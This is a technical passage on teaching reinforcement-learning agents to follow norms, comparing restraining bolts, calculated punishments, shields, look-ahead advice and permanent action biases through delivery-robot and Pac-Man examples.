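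With γ = 0.9, cutting the tree is worth 50 points immediately and 100 points six steps later, so to deter cutting, the bonus the merchant gives up has to exceed 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14. But if the bonus is above 59.99, the merchant does better by staying with the bandits and collecting it on every step. No single bonus can prevent both behaviours. In experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

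The normative restraining bolt describes violations instead of compliance and punishes them, so an agent gains nothing from a norm that is not in force. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily leads to a sanction.

After each violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. Without the reset, an agent that broke a rule once would not be punished for breaking it again. A permission works as a reward that cancels the punishment, although the designer must ensure that the agent cannot exploit the exception.

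Contrary-to-duty norms have their own punishments. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120, for a total of 125, if it was attacked there and did not hand over its goods. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area on the map, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through that area offered more resources.

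### Calculating or searching for the punishments

Neufeld and colleagues found the figures of 5 and 120 by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced an algorithm that calculates the punishments. The designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm treats each as a separate objective. It first finds the policies that would be optimal under some choice of punishments. It then picks the policy that best respects the ranking and solves a linear program for the smallest punishments that make this policy optimal.

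For the delivery robot, there are only two policies to compare, so the program looks for the smallest punishment p for stepping onto the lawn such that

7.29 ≥ 9.00 − p + ε

where ε is a small safety margin that the designer chooses, not the exploration rate. The answer is 1.71 plus the margin, so the method automates the break-even calculation. For the merchant's two norms, it gave 2.9 and 67.7, little more than half of the punishments chosen by hand.

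The method can also resolve conflicts between norms. In another test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. With only the lower-priority norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it went through the unavoidable dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided the other one.

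The calculated punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller punishment. This is probably because the merchant earns reward at the market anyway, while the dangerous areas lie on the more profitable route. The size of a punishment reflects how much the task's rewards favour violating the norm, as well as how important the norm is.

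Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the calculated punishments violates the norms as little as possible, in order of priority. Violations are discounted over time, so later ones count less than earlier ones. The calculation is also slow, taking about two and a half hours for the two conflicting norms on this small map, on a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

Pac-Man has far too many states for this method, so Neufeld and colleagues (2026) searched for punishments instead. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of values between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents on each combination and scored the results. They used two learning algorithms: a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

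The hardest tests combined the ban on eating ghosts with an obligation to eat one before the score reached 100. The obligation took priority, so the best an agent could normally do was eat exactly one ghost. In some tests, a contrary-to-duty norm also required Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Games with deadline missed | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
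|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| Deadline | PPO | 6% | not reported | 83% |
| Deadline and ban | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| Deadline and ban | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Deadline, ban and stop | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% |
| Deadline, ban and stop | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% |

PPO came close to the ideal. DQN failed when it had to learn the deadline and the ban together. Its agents missed the deadline in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the remaining games, about half of the total, the score must have stayed below 100, so DQN did even worse than you would conclude from the 41% alone. An agent that loses before scoring 100 has not missed the deadline, so a low violation rate can be a sign of failure at the task.

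DQN agents that learned from images of the game could handle the ban or the deadline alone, but not a conflict between them. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the long delay between the agent's decision not to eat a ghost and its punishment for missing the deadline. They suggest potential-based shaping as a future remedy, though they expect it would need adapting. The robot with the late penalty had the same problem, and a potential reduced its violations from about 300 to about 17.

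### Ranking compliance first

A designer can also keep the task reward and the compliance signal separate instead of adding them together. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the agent two Q-values for each action, one estimating the task reward and the other estimating future violations. The second is learned from a reward of −1 whenever a theorem prover finds that the chosen action breaks a norm and 0 otherwise.

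A policy is "ethical" in this framework if no other policy has a higher non-compliance value from any state, meaning it has the lowest expected discounted count of violations. An "ethical-optimal" policy earns the most task reward among the ethical ones. For example, if the robot could choose between the lawn, a path of four steps and a path of six, both paths would be ethical but only the shorter one would be ethical-optimal. In each state, the agent keeps the actions with the best non-compliance value, then takes whichever of them has the best task value.

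Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical, because doubling it, for example, doubles every policy's non-compliance value and leaves their order the same. This does not contradict the break-even calculation, because here the agent never trades violations against task reward. Neufeld also tests a version that allows this trade by adding a weighted non-compliance value to the task value. For the delivery robot, that weight would have to exceed 1.71.

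Strict ranking spares the designer from having to know how much reward a violation would earn. If the delivery reward rises to 20 or 2,000, the robot still takes the path. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives objectives of this kind from axioms about rational preference. Under these objectives, an infinitesimal gain in the first priority outranks a large gain in the second. *LPPG-RL* (2025) extends strict ranking to continuous actions, such as steering angles. It also argues for ranking constraints rather than leaving them unordered, because unordered constraints may be impossible to satisfy together when they conflict. Conflicts are a difficulty for other formal approaches too. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) expresses norms as deontic-logic constraints on a reward-maximising agent, but leaves conflicts for later work.

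Strict ranking can stop an agent from doing its task, because the task often carries some unavoidable risk of violation. When Neufeld tried it in a larger Pac-Man maze, Pac-Man stayed where he started, since he could not eat a ghost there. In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because its highest priority is to avoid collisions and every trip carries some risk of one. This is a strong objection because the car is following its ranking correctly, so a better learning algorithm would not change its behaviour.

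They soften the ranking by giving each norm a weight of b raised to the power of its rank when they score the policies found in their search. With b = 10, avoiding all violations of the lower norm counts for 10 times as much as a perfect game score, and avoiding all violations of the higher norm counts for 100 times as much. A large improvement on the lower norm can then make up for a slight deterioration on the higher one. In one set of norms, raising b towards a strict ranking brought only marginal gains on the higher norm and many more violations of the lower one. But with a softened ranking, the designer again has to decide how much compliance with one norm to give up for compliance with another.

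### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, so it can prevent violations from the first step of training, even if the agent has not learned the norm or its value estimates are wrong. This is the most direct method for a rule such as "do not step onto the lawn", where a single move is clearly forbidden.

Neufeld tested one on a small Pac-Man game in which eating the ghost was forbidden. The shield, which the paper calls a normative supervisor, used a theorem prover to remove forbidden moves from the agent's options. It ran only in the test games, after training:

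| Training | Shield in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The shield eliminated violations, but an agent that had trained without it played badly under it. Neufeld explains this with a car whose usual route crosses private land. A car stopped only at the boundary has to turn back, whereas a car that had learned the rule would have taken another road from the start. Agents that had learned the norm and also had the shield did best on every measure except violations, eating about one ghost in a thousand games. Neufeld traced that case to Pac-Man accidentally running into the ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

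Some of the loss in performance comes from adding the shield after training. If the shield is running while the agent learns, the Q-values reflect the moves that are actually available, and the agent can plan around the ban. But the agent still depends on the shield. Its value estimate for a move it has never been allowed to make contains no information about the norm, so it may break the rule as soon as somebody removes the shield.

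A shield has other limits, no matter when it is added. It has to identify a forbidden action before the agent takes it, which often requires a model of the action's consequences. A shield that checks one action at a time has difficulty enforcing deadlines, because the agent can miss a deadline without any single action breaking the norm. When every available action breaks a norm, Neufeld's supervisor picks the least bad one, so even a shield needs a way to rank violations.

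This happened in the larger maze, where two ghosts could trap Pac-Man so that he had to eat one of them. With only the shield, Pac-Man ate about 0.043 forbidden ghosts per game, slightly more than the 0.034 eaten by agents that had learned from the weighted sum of task and non-compliance values. Those agents had learned to avoid some of the traps, whereas the shield could act only after Pac-Man was trapped. With both methods, Pac-Man ate 0.021 per game.

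## Putting the potential on actions

A potential on states cannot influence the delivery robot's first step, because it shifts the estimates for both moves by the same amount. To influence that step, a designer can score state-action pairs, using Φ(s, a) instead of Φ(s), and give the compliant action the higher score. The robot must then use the potential when it chooses an action as well as in its reward. If it uses the potential only in its reward, it may do the opposite of what the designer intended.

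### Two actions in the same state

When the potential is defined on states, two actions in the same state can receive different shaping rewards only if they lead to different states. An agent with a Q-table has to learn these differences separately for each state. If forty cells border the lawn, the robot may have to step onto the grass from every one of them before the lawn's low potential has lowered all the corresponding Q-value estimates.

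A potential defined only on states cannot distinguish between actions that lead to the same state. Suppose a rule obliges the robot to ring a bell as it turns a blind corner. It ends up in the same cell whether or not it rings the bell, so it earns the same shaping reward either way. The designer could add "rang the bell on the last move" to the state, but it is simpler to put the potential on actions.

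*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a potential "uniform" if it has the same value for all actions in a state and "nonuniform" if it depends on the action. A norm about which action to take requires a nonuniform potential.

### Look-ahead advice

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to state-action pairs in 2003, in two versions. In look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

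F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent's policy picks in the next state. The rewards telescope as before, under the same conditions, and over a run that starts with action a₀ in state s₀ they add up to −Φ(s₀, a₀). For any fixed policy, therefore,

Q′^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

and an agent that learns the optimal policy ends up with the values

Q̂(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

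With a potential on states, the subtracted number was the same for every action, so the best action didn't change. Here the number depends on the action and is largest for the actions that the designer scored highest. To undo this, the agent adds the potential back and chooses the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a). That sum is Q∗(s, a), so the chosen action is optimal under the base reward.

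If the robot receives a penalty of 2 for its first step onto the lawn, the path is optimal, at 7.29 against 7.00 for the lawn. The designer sets Φ = 3 for taking the path from the start and Φ = 0 for every other move, including stepping onto the lawn. Taking the path now earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, and stepping onto the lawn earns 0. The learned values are 4.29 for the path and 7.00 for the lawn. Adding Φ back gives 7.29 against 7.00, so the robot takes the path and complies with the norm.

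If the programmer leaves out that last step, the robot compares 4.29 with 7.00 and crosses the lawn. It violates the norm because of a potential that was meant to favour the path, even though compliance is optimal under the base reward and the robot has learned perfectly. The mistake is easy to make because much learning software lets the user supply a reward function but chooses actions itself. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, likewise note that invariance depends on correcting the final Q-values for the potential. Look-ahead advice changes both the reward and how the agent selects actions, although Bahrpeyma writes that such advice must change only the action selection.

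### The next action in the update

The potential also affects the update, because Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state. That action is chosen by the highest Q̂ + Φ rather than the highest Q̂.

Suppose the robot sets out from a depot one move before the start. With the penalty in place, the move from the depot is worth 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. A correct update uses the path as the next action. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.70 and the discounted learned value is 0.9 × 4.29 = 3.86, which add up to the correct 6.56. An update based on the action with the highest Q̂ uses the lawn instead and gives 0.9 × 7.00 = 6.30.

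A program does worse if it mixes the two rules, using the path for the shaping reward but the highest Q̂ for the learned value. Its estimate is then 2.70 + 6.30 = 9.00, which is more than the robot can earn from the depot by any route. In a larger map, such an estimate could draw the robot to the depot from elsewhere.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, write out the rule for choosing the next action, in a version for agents that maximise average reward. Their agent learns values, Q̂, from which it can recover the best policy for the original problem. They stress that Q̂ is not the optimal value function of the shaped problem, since the agent does not try to maximise the shaped reward. In the robot's case, an ordinary learner that did so would take the lawn.

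*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) extends both versions of the method to agents whose policies assign a probability to each action. The same correction is available for these agents.

### Look-back advice

In look-back advice, the shaping reward compares the current pair with the previous one:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / γ

Suppose the agent has taken a₀ in s₀ and now has to choose an action a₁ in s₁. From this choice onwards, the discounted shaping rewards are:

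- this step: Φ(s₁, a₁) − Φ(s₀, a₀) / γ
- next step, times γ: γΦ(s₂, a₂) − Φ(s₁, a₁)
- the step after, times γ²: γ²Φ(s₃, a₃) − γΦ(s₂, a₂)

The first line adds the potential of the current action, Φ(s₁, a₁), and the second subtracts it. This leaves only −Φ(s₀, a₀) / γ, which depends on the agent's previous state and action. The values of all actions available in s₁ therefore shift by the same amount, so the agent can compare its learned values directly without adding anything back.

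With the same potential as before, the robot gains 3 on its first move along the path. On its second move it loses 3 / 0.9 = 3.33, or 3 when discounted one step back to the start. These cancel, so the path is still worth 7.29 and the lawn 7.00.

Look-back advice suits software that handles action selection itself, but for norms it has the drawback of working only through rewards, so it cannot influence an action the agent has not yet tried. With all estimates at 0, the robot's first choice is random, as it was with a potential on states. Under look-ahead advice, the robot compares 0 + 3 with 0 + 0 and takes the path on its first trip.

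The cancellation can also fail in a Q-table. It relies on subtracting the potential of the move the agent actually made, but a table has only one entry for each state-action pair, however the agent got there. Suppose the robot reaches the first path cell from the start half the time and from a side gate, whose potential is 0, the other half. It loses 3.33 on its next move if it came from the start and nothing if it came from the gate. The estimate for that move settles around the average, 8.10 − 1.67 = 6.43, instead of the 4.77 that is correct after arriving from the start. The estimate for taking the path from the start is then 3 + 0.9 × 6.43 = 8.79, although the path is worth only 7.29.

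This error happens to favour the norm, but a large enough potential could change which action looks best, and the method would lose its invariance. The designer can avoid the problem by having the agent learn from the total return of each episode, or by including the previous move in the state.

### Starting the Q-table at the potential

Wiewiora proved that a potential on states has the same effect as a different set of starting estimates. For look-ahead advice the match is even closer. Compare an agent that receives look-ahead advice and starts with Q̂(s, a) = 0 with an agent that receives no shaping and starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s, a). At the outset,

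Q(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

If this equation holds before an update, both agents pick the same next action, a∗, because both look for the highest value of the same quantity. The unshaped agent changes its estimate by

α [ r + γQ(s′, a∗) − Q(s, a) ]

Replacing each Q with Q̂ + Φ turns this into

α [ r + γΦ(s′, a∗) − Φ(s, a) + γQ̂(s′, a∗) − Q̂(s, a) ]

which is the change made by the agent with look-ahead advice. The equation therefore still holds after the update, and so after every later one. Once the shaped agent has added Φ back, both agents choose from identical numbers, so they behave alike under any rule for choosing actions, not only under the common ones.

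With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot's first trip along the path moves Q̂ from 0 to −1.5, which becomes 1.5 once the robot adds 3. An unshaped robot that starts with an estimate of 3 also goes to 1.5. The estimate halves on each of the next two trips, to 0.75 and then 0.375. By the fourth trip, value from the goal has spread back along the path, so the estimate rises to 0.64 and then climbs towards 7.29. The penalty for the first accidental crossing of the lawn lowers the estimate for crossing to −1. The robot will normally keep to the path throughout, except when it explores.

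The potential is thus a first guess at the value of each action, which experience later replaces. If the designer removed the penalty, the robot would still start out on the path, but by its fifth accidental crossing, after about a hundred starts, its estimate for the lawn would reach 7.31 and it would switch to the lawn. Moving the potential from states to actions prevents the first deliberate violation without changing the policy the robot finally learns.

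Wiewiora advises designers with a finite set of states to build the potential into the starting Q-values and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. This also helps when a norm potential is defined on actions, because the learned Q-table already includes Φ and nobody has to remember to add it back when copying the table to another robot.

With a neural network, the designer can't set the estimates one by one, because adjusting the network for one action also changes its output for others. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. The designer can instead keep Φ as a separate function and add it to the network's output, both when the agent chooses an action and when it picks the next action for the update.

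### An algorithm for a Q-table

The procedure below is Q-learning with look-ahead advice and ε-greedy choice. The reward r includes any penalty for violations.

1. Set Q̂(s, a) to 0 for every state and action. Choose Φ(s, a), with a value of 0 in terminal states.
2. In state s, take a random action with probability ε. Otherwise take the action with the highest Q̂(s, a) + Φ(s, a).
3. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
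4. If s′ is terminal, set the target to r − Φ(s, a). If not, find the action a∗ with the highest Q̂(s′, a∗) + Φ(s′, a∗), and set the target to r + γΦ(s′, a∗) − Φ(s, a) + γQ̂(s′, a∗).
5. Move Q̂(s, a) towards the target by a fraction α of the difference.
6. Continue from s′, or start a new episode if s′ is terminal.
7. After training, set ε to 0 and go on choosing by Q̂ + Φ.

The shorter version starts the table at Φ, runs ordinary Q-learning on r, and never uses Φ again. If both programs receive the same random numbers, they take the same actions, except where rounding errors change a choice. A programmer can run them side by side as a test, since a mistake in step 2 or step 4 will soon make their actions differ.

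### A permanent action bias

A designer may want the agent to follow the norm even when violating it earns more reward. One way is to leave the reward and the update unchanged and add a score to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) classifies methods by the stage of learning at which advice enters. Under this scheme, this kind of advice acts on the decision rather than on the reward, the value function or the policy.

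Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, call adding the score only during action selection action biasing. They distinguish it from Q augmentation, in which the agent also adds the score in the update, and which they note is equivalent to look-ahead advice under standard conditions. The two methods may differ by a single line of code, but learning gradually cancels the score's influence in Q augmentation, while the influence is permanent in action biasing.

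With no penalty, violating the norm yields more reward than complying. An agent with an action bias learns the ordinary values, 7.29 for the path and 9.00 for the lawn. Adding a bias of 3 to the path's value raises it to 10.29, so the robot complies however long it trains. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the path first and the lawn second.

| Penalty | Method | Learned values | Values used to choose | Robot takes |
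|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Look-ahead advice | 4.29, 7.00 | 7.29, 7.00 | Path |
| 2 | Look-ahead advice, Φ not added back | 4.29, 7.00 | 4.29, 7.00 | Lawn |
| 2 | Action bias | 7.29, 7.00 | 10.29, 7.00 | Path |
| None | Look-ahead advice | 4.29, 9.00 | 7.29, 9.00 | Lawn |
| None | Action bias | 7.29, 9.00 | 10.29, 9.00 | Path |

The bias achieves this by giving up invariance, so if the designer puts it on the wrong action, further training will not correct the mistake. The bias must exceed 1.71 to work, which is also the break-even figure for a penalty on the first step.

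The designer could instead add the 3 points to the reward as a plain bonus for taking the path. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a bonus, which depends on the action and is not a difference of potentials, does not telescope and may change which action is best. Here, the designer would add the bonus in order to change the robot's best action.

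Forbes and colleagues, by contrast, adjust a bonus whenever it would change which actions are optimal. If the robot received a bonus of 3 for the path and no penalty for the lawn, the ideal form of their method would cut the bonus to just under 1.71, so the lawn would still be slightly better than the path. They designed the method to encourage exploration in games where rewards are rare, and it beat earlier methods in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously difficult game of this kind.

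### What the bias does to planning

An action bias affects only the decision where it applies, whereas a penalty affects every decision that leads up to a possible violation. Suppose the depot has a second exit, onto a street that leads to the goal in four steps without touching the lawn. Through the first exit, the robot needs three steps if it crosses the lawn and five if it takes the path. There is no penalty, only a bias of 3 towards the path.

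Ordinary Q-learning computes values as if the robot will take the action with the highest Q-value at the start, which is the lawn. This makes the first exit worth 0.9 × 9.00 = 8.10 and the street 7.29, so the robot leaves by the first exit. When it reaches the start, the bias sends it along the path. It takes five steps, for a return of 6.56, although it could have complied in four by taking the street. With a penalty of 2 on the lawn instead of a bias, the first exit would be worth 6.56 and the robot would take the street.

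The programmer can fix this by having the update use the action the robot will actually take, given the bias, while still leaving the score itself out of the update. The robot then values the first exit at 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56 and chooses the street. Learning rules such as Sarsa do much the same, since they update from the agent's own next action, but they also count the occasional random move.

Even with this fix, the robot learns no more about the norm than it would from a shield, and it will cross the grass as soon as somebody removes the bias. This can be an advantage if the norm is likely to change. If roadworks block the path and an exception allows the robot onto the grass, the designer can set the bias to 0 for the day without retraining the robot. A robot that had learned from a penalty would need retraining, unless its state already recorded whether the exception applied.

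### Evidence on action biases

Knox and Stone (2012) compared several ways of using an action score. A person watched an agent and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of what it did, and a model of this feedback provided the score. The agent then learned two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. On both tasks, the two most effective techniques affected only how the agent chose its actions, and one of them was biasing that choice. Q augmentation came next, and adding the score directly to the reward came last. On the pole task, even the best setting for the added reward made no significant difference.

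They conclude that a score helps more when it guides the choice of action than when it interferes with the update. However, they measured success by reward on the task and made the bias fade after each episode. An earlier comparison, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010), explains that the optimal policies stay unchanged only if the bias fades. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) also relies on fading. A designer who needs the norm to override the task has to keep the bias at full strength.

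Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested a permanent bias for moral norms. They annotated the source code of 25 text adventure games, grading immoral actions from 1 to 3. A language model trained on everyday moral judgements rated how immoral each action the agent was considering was. If the rating passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from the action's Q-value, which in practice banned the action. For comparison, other agents lost 0.5 points of reward for each immoral action. "Perfect labels" in the table means the agent used the game's own annotations instead of the language model.

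| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Action bias, language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Action bias, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The bias reduced immorality by 39% with the language model and by 96% with perfect labels, with almost no loss of progress. It also lowered the rate of immoral actions throughout training. Subtracting an amount proportional to the model's rating, without a threshold, worked less well. Immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%, because the ratings were noisy and affected harmless actions.

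The comparison with the penalty has limited value because a bias of 10 is close to a ban, whereas a penalty of 0.5 is small. A larger penalty might have done better. The experiments also didn't test a serious conflict between norm and task, since no agent completed even 4% of the average game. Human experts who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12, and 17.2% of the actions that earned them points were immoral. An agent good enough to finish a game would have to give up far more to obey the bias.

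Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a penalty can depend on what an action leads to, while their bias is assigned before the action happens. The robot can recognise in advance that stepping onto the lawn is forbidden, but it could not recognise that leaving the gate open is forbidden unless its designer had foreseen that the dog would escape.

The loss in performance is much clearer in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which steered agents only after they had learned to maximise points in ten text-based games. It mixed the trained agent's action probabilities with those from a classifier for a particular kind of unethical behaviour, rather than adding a score to the Q-values. The agents averaged 29.67 points without steering, 15.6 with equal weight on the two sources, and 11.9 with all the weight on the classifier. The last figure is no better than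 a random agent's 11.98, which is unsurprising because the steered agent was ignoring points altogether.

On a scale where the random agent scores 100 for killing, the unsteered agents scored 162. Equal weighting lowered this to 101, and full weight on the classifier lowered it to 50. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran an older method that subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of harmful actions during training. It scored 102 for killing, about the same as equal weighting, but kept 27.65 points. The two methods use different classifiers, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits the results with shields in Pac-Man, where an agent restricted only after training also played badly. Where possible, designers should apply the bias during training.

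### When to choose a bias over a potential

Like a potential on states, look-ahead advice suits a norm that should give way whenever breaking it yields more task reward. If the norm should take priority over the task and the designer can change the reward, a penalty is usually better than a bias, because it lets the agent plan for the norm well in advance.

A permanent bias makes sense when the designer can't change the reward or retrain the agent, or needs to switch the norm on and off. It is also more honest than using a potential and hoping that it outweighs the task reward. The designer should present the bias as a deliberate departure from the base reward, state its size, and not cite the policy-invariance theorem to support it. Someone who reads that a robot with a permanent bias uses "potential-based shaping" may reasonably but wrongly infer that its final behaviour depends on the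 base reward alone.

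## Deriving a potential from a written norm

In the examples so far, the designer chose each score by hand. That is easy for one robot at the edge of a lawn, but a real map may have thousands of states where a move leads to a violation, sometimes several steps later. If the norm is written as a logical formula, a program can calculate the scores instead. Jiang and colleagues published a complete method for this in 2020.

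### From a formula to a score

The method has six steps:

1. Label each state with the facts that the norm mentions, such as "on the lawn".
2. Write the norm as a formula of temporal logic. The lawn rule becomes □¬lawn, where □ means "always".
3. Translate the formula into an automaton, as for a restraining bolt, to record whether a violation has happened.
4. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that each combined state is a state of the environment paired with a state of the automaton.
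5. Find the safe set, W, which contains every pair of state and action from which the agent can avoid a violation with certainty.
6. Give every pair in W the same score, C, and every other pair a lower score, d(s, a).

The potential is therefore

Φ(s, a) = C if (s, a) is in W, and d(s, a) otherwise

C can be any number, and d can be any function whose value stays below C. In one example, Jiang and colleagues set C to 1 and d to the negative distance between the agent's state and the nearest safe state, so the score falls as the agent moves further from compliance. The agent learns with look-ahead advice, adding Φ back when it chooses an action.

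The labels can come from a source other than the agent's own sensors. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) allows the authority that imposes a rule to use different features from the agent. For example, a council could label the lawn from its own map of the park while the robot navigates by camera.

To find W, a program starts with every action in every state and deletes those that could lead straight to a violation. Some states may then have no actions left, so the program also deletes every action that could lead to one of those states, and repeats this until nothing changes. The score therefore also falls for moves that are harmless in themselves but could lead to a violation later. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must always keep a person in view. A move is outside the safe set if the person could walk into a side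 room on the next step and the robot would lose sight of them.

For this calculation, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or rewards. The correct definition of W is in the paper's appendix. The main text reverses it and describes the pairs from which the agent can avoid complying.

Jiang and colleagues designed the method for tasks that never end, in which the agent maximises its average reward per step instead of a discounted return. The shaping reward, F = Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), therefore has no discount factor. Its average per step approaches zero as the run gets longer, because the sum telescopes. The same potential works with discounting if terminal states have a potential of 0.

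### A prohibition

For the lawn rule, the automaton needs only two states, "not broken" and "broken". With C = 1 and the distance score, the robot's potential is:

| State | Action | In the safe set? | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | take the path | Yes | 1 |
| Start | step onto the lawn | No | 0 |
| Path 1, 2 and 3 | go on | Yes | 1 |
| Lawn | go on | No | −1 |

Stepping onto the lawn scores 0 because the start is a safe state and so has a distance of 0. The lawn is one move from a safe state, so continuing from there scores −1.

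On its first trip, the robot compares 0 + 1 for the path with 0 + 0 for the lawn and takes the path. With a learning rate of 0.5, the figure for the path falls only to 0.86 by the third trip, then rises as value from the goal reaches the start. It fell to 0.375 when the designer scored only the first move, with a potential of 3. The drop is smaller here because every cell on the path has a high potential, so the robot loses only 0.1 in shaping reward on each move until the last. A calculated potential covers the whole compliant route, which a designer working by hand might not think to do.

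However, requiring certainty can make the safe set useless. Suppose that moving on from Path 2 carries a 1% chance of slipping onto the grass. The program deletes that action, which leaves Path 2 with no actions, so it then deletes the move from Path 1 to Path 2, and then the move from the start to Path 1. Only the move from Path 3 to the goal remains in the safe set. Both moves at the start are now outside the set and get the same distance score, although taking the path leads to a violation on one trip in a hundred and crossing the lawn leads to one on every trip.

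The designer could ignore very unlikely transitions when calculating W, but would lose the guarantee. A norm could also specify how much risk is acceptable. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* builds its norms on a probabilistic temporal logic, which can express a requirement such as "stay off the lawn with a probability of at least 99%". However, it uses the norms to constrain the agent's policy, not to derive a potential.

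### An obligation with a deadline

Now suppose a fence closes off the lawn, and the robot must ring its bell before it reaches the customer's door. It can ring in any path cell, which takes one step and leaves it where it is. Ringing delays the delivery, so from Path 3, ringing first is worth 9 and going straight to the door is worth 10. A penalty of more than 1 for arriving without having rung makes compliance optimal.

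In the notation that Neufeld and colleagues use for violations, the robot breaks this norm if ¬bell U door is true, meaning that the bell stays silent until the robot is at the door. The automaton has three states: "not yet rung", "rung" and "broken". Some of the resulting scores are:

| Position | Bell so far | Action | In the safe set? | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 2 | not rung | go on | Yes | 1 |
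| Path 3 | not rung | go on | No | 0 |
| Path 3 | not rung | ring | Yes | 1 |
| Path 3 | rung | go on | Yes | 1 |

The same move from Path 3 to the door scores 0 or 1, depending on what the robot did earlier. A potential that depends only on position and action cannot represent this.

The robot needs the memory too. If it observes only its position, ringing at Path 3 leaves it in the same state. If it prefers to ring there, it will keep ringing and will deliver only if random exploration moves it on. Once its state includes whether it has rung, it can learn to ring once and go on. If the deadline is a clock time, the state must also include the time. For example, if noon is five steps away, the robot can wait once at the start and still deliver on time along the path, but if it waits twice it will be late.

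Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the potential generally depends on the past. They avoid this dependence by using only invariant formulas, which restrict each state by itself, as the lawn rule does. They argue that the task reward depends only on the current state and action, so a potential that depends only on these is enough. This argument fails when the base reward includes a penalty for missing a deadline, because the penalty also depends on the past.

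Bahrpeyma points out that once the automaton's state is part of the agent's state, the potential is a fixed function again, so the usual invariance result applies. An agent with a neural network can also use the automaton's state. In their Pac-Man experiments, Neufeld and colleagues gave the network one extra input for each automaton state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others.

Some obligations have no deadline, such as "deliver the parcel eventually". The robot might still deliver later, however long it delays, so no single step breaks the rule and the safe set cannot represent it. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) combines the environment with a more general automaton that can handle such obligations. For most norms, adding a deadline is simpler.

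### Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

Jiang and colleagues compared their potential with a shield that blocked actions violating the formula and with a baseline agent without advice. They tested formulas that were good advice for earning reward and formulas that were not.

In one task, a robot had to find and clean dirty cells on a grid map of a building, and the advice was always to stay in the kitchen. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, the shielded robot did well from the start. The robot with the potential soon caught up, and both learned much faster than the baseline. The researchers then made the advice incorrect by adding dirty cells in the corridor. The shield still gave its robot a head start but kept it from finding the extra reward. The robot with the potential started ahead of the baseline and later learned to clean the corridor too.

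In another version, dirt appeared where a person had been, and the advice was to keep the person in view. When the person was the only source of dirt, the shielded robot did best. The other two had not reached the optimal average reward after 100,000 steps, because they kept exploring at random and could lose sight of the person. When the corridor also needed cleaning, the best policy was to stay there and let the person go. The shielded robot could not learn this policy, but the robot with the potential coped with the bad advice and at first learned faster than the baseline.

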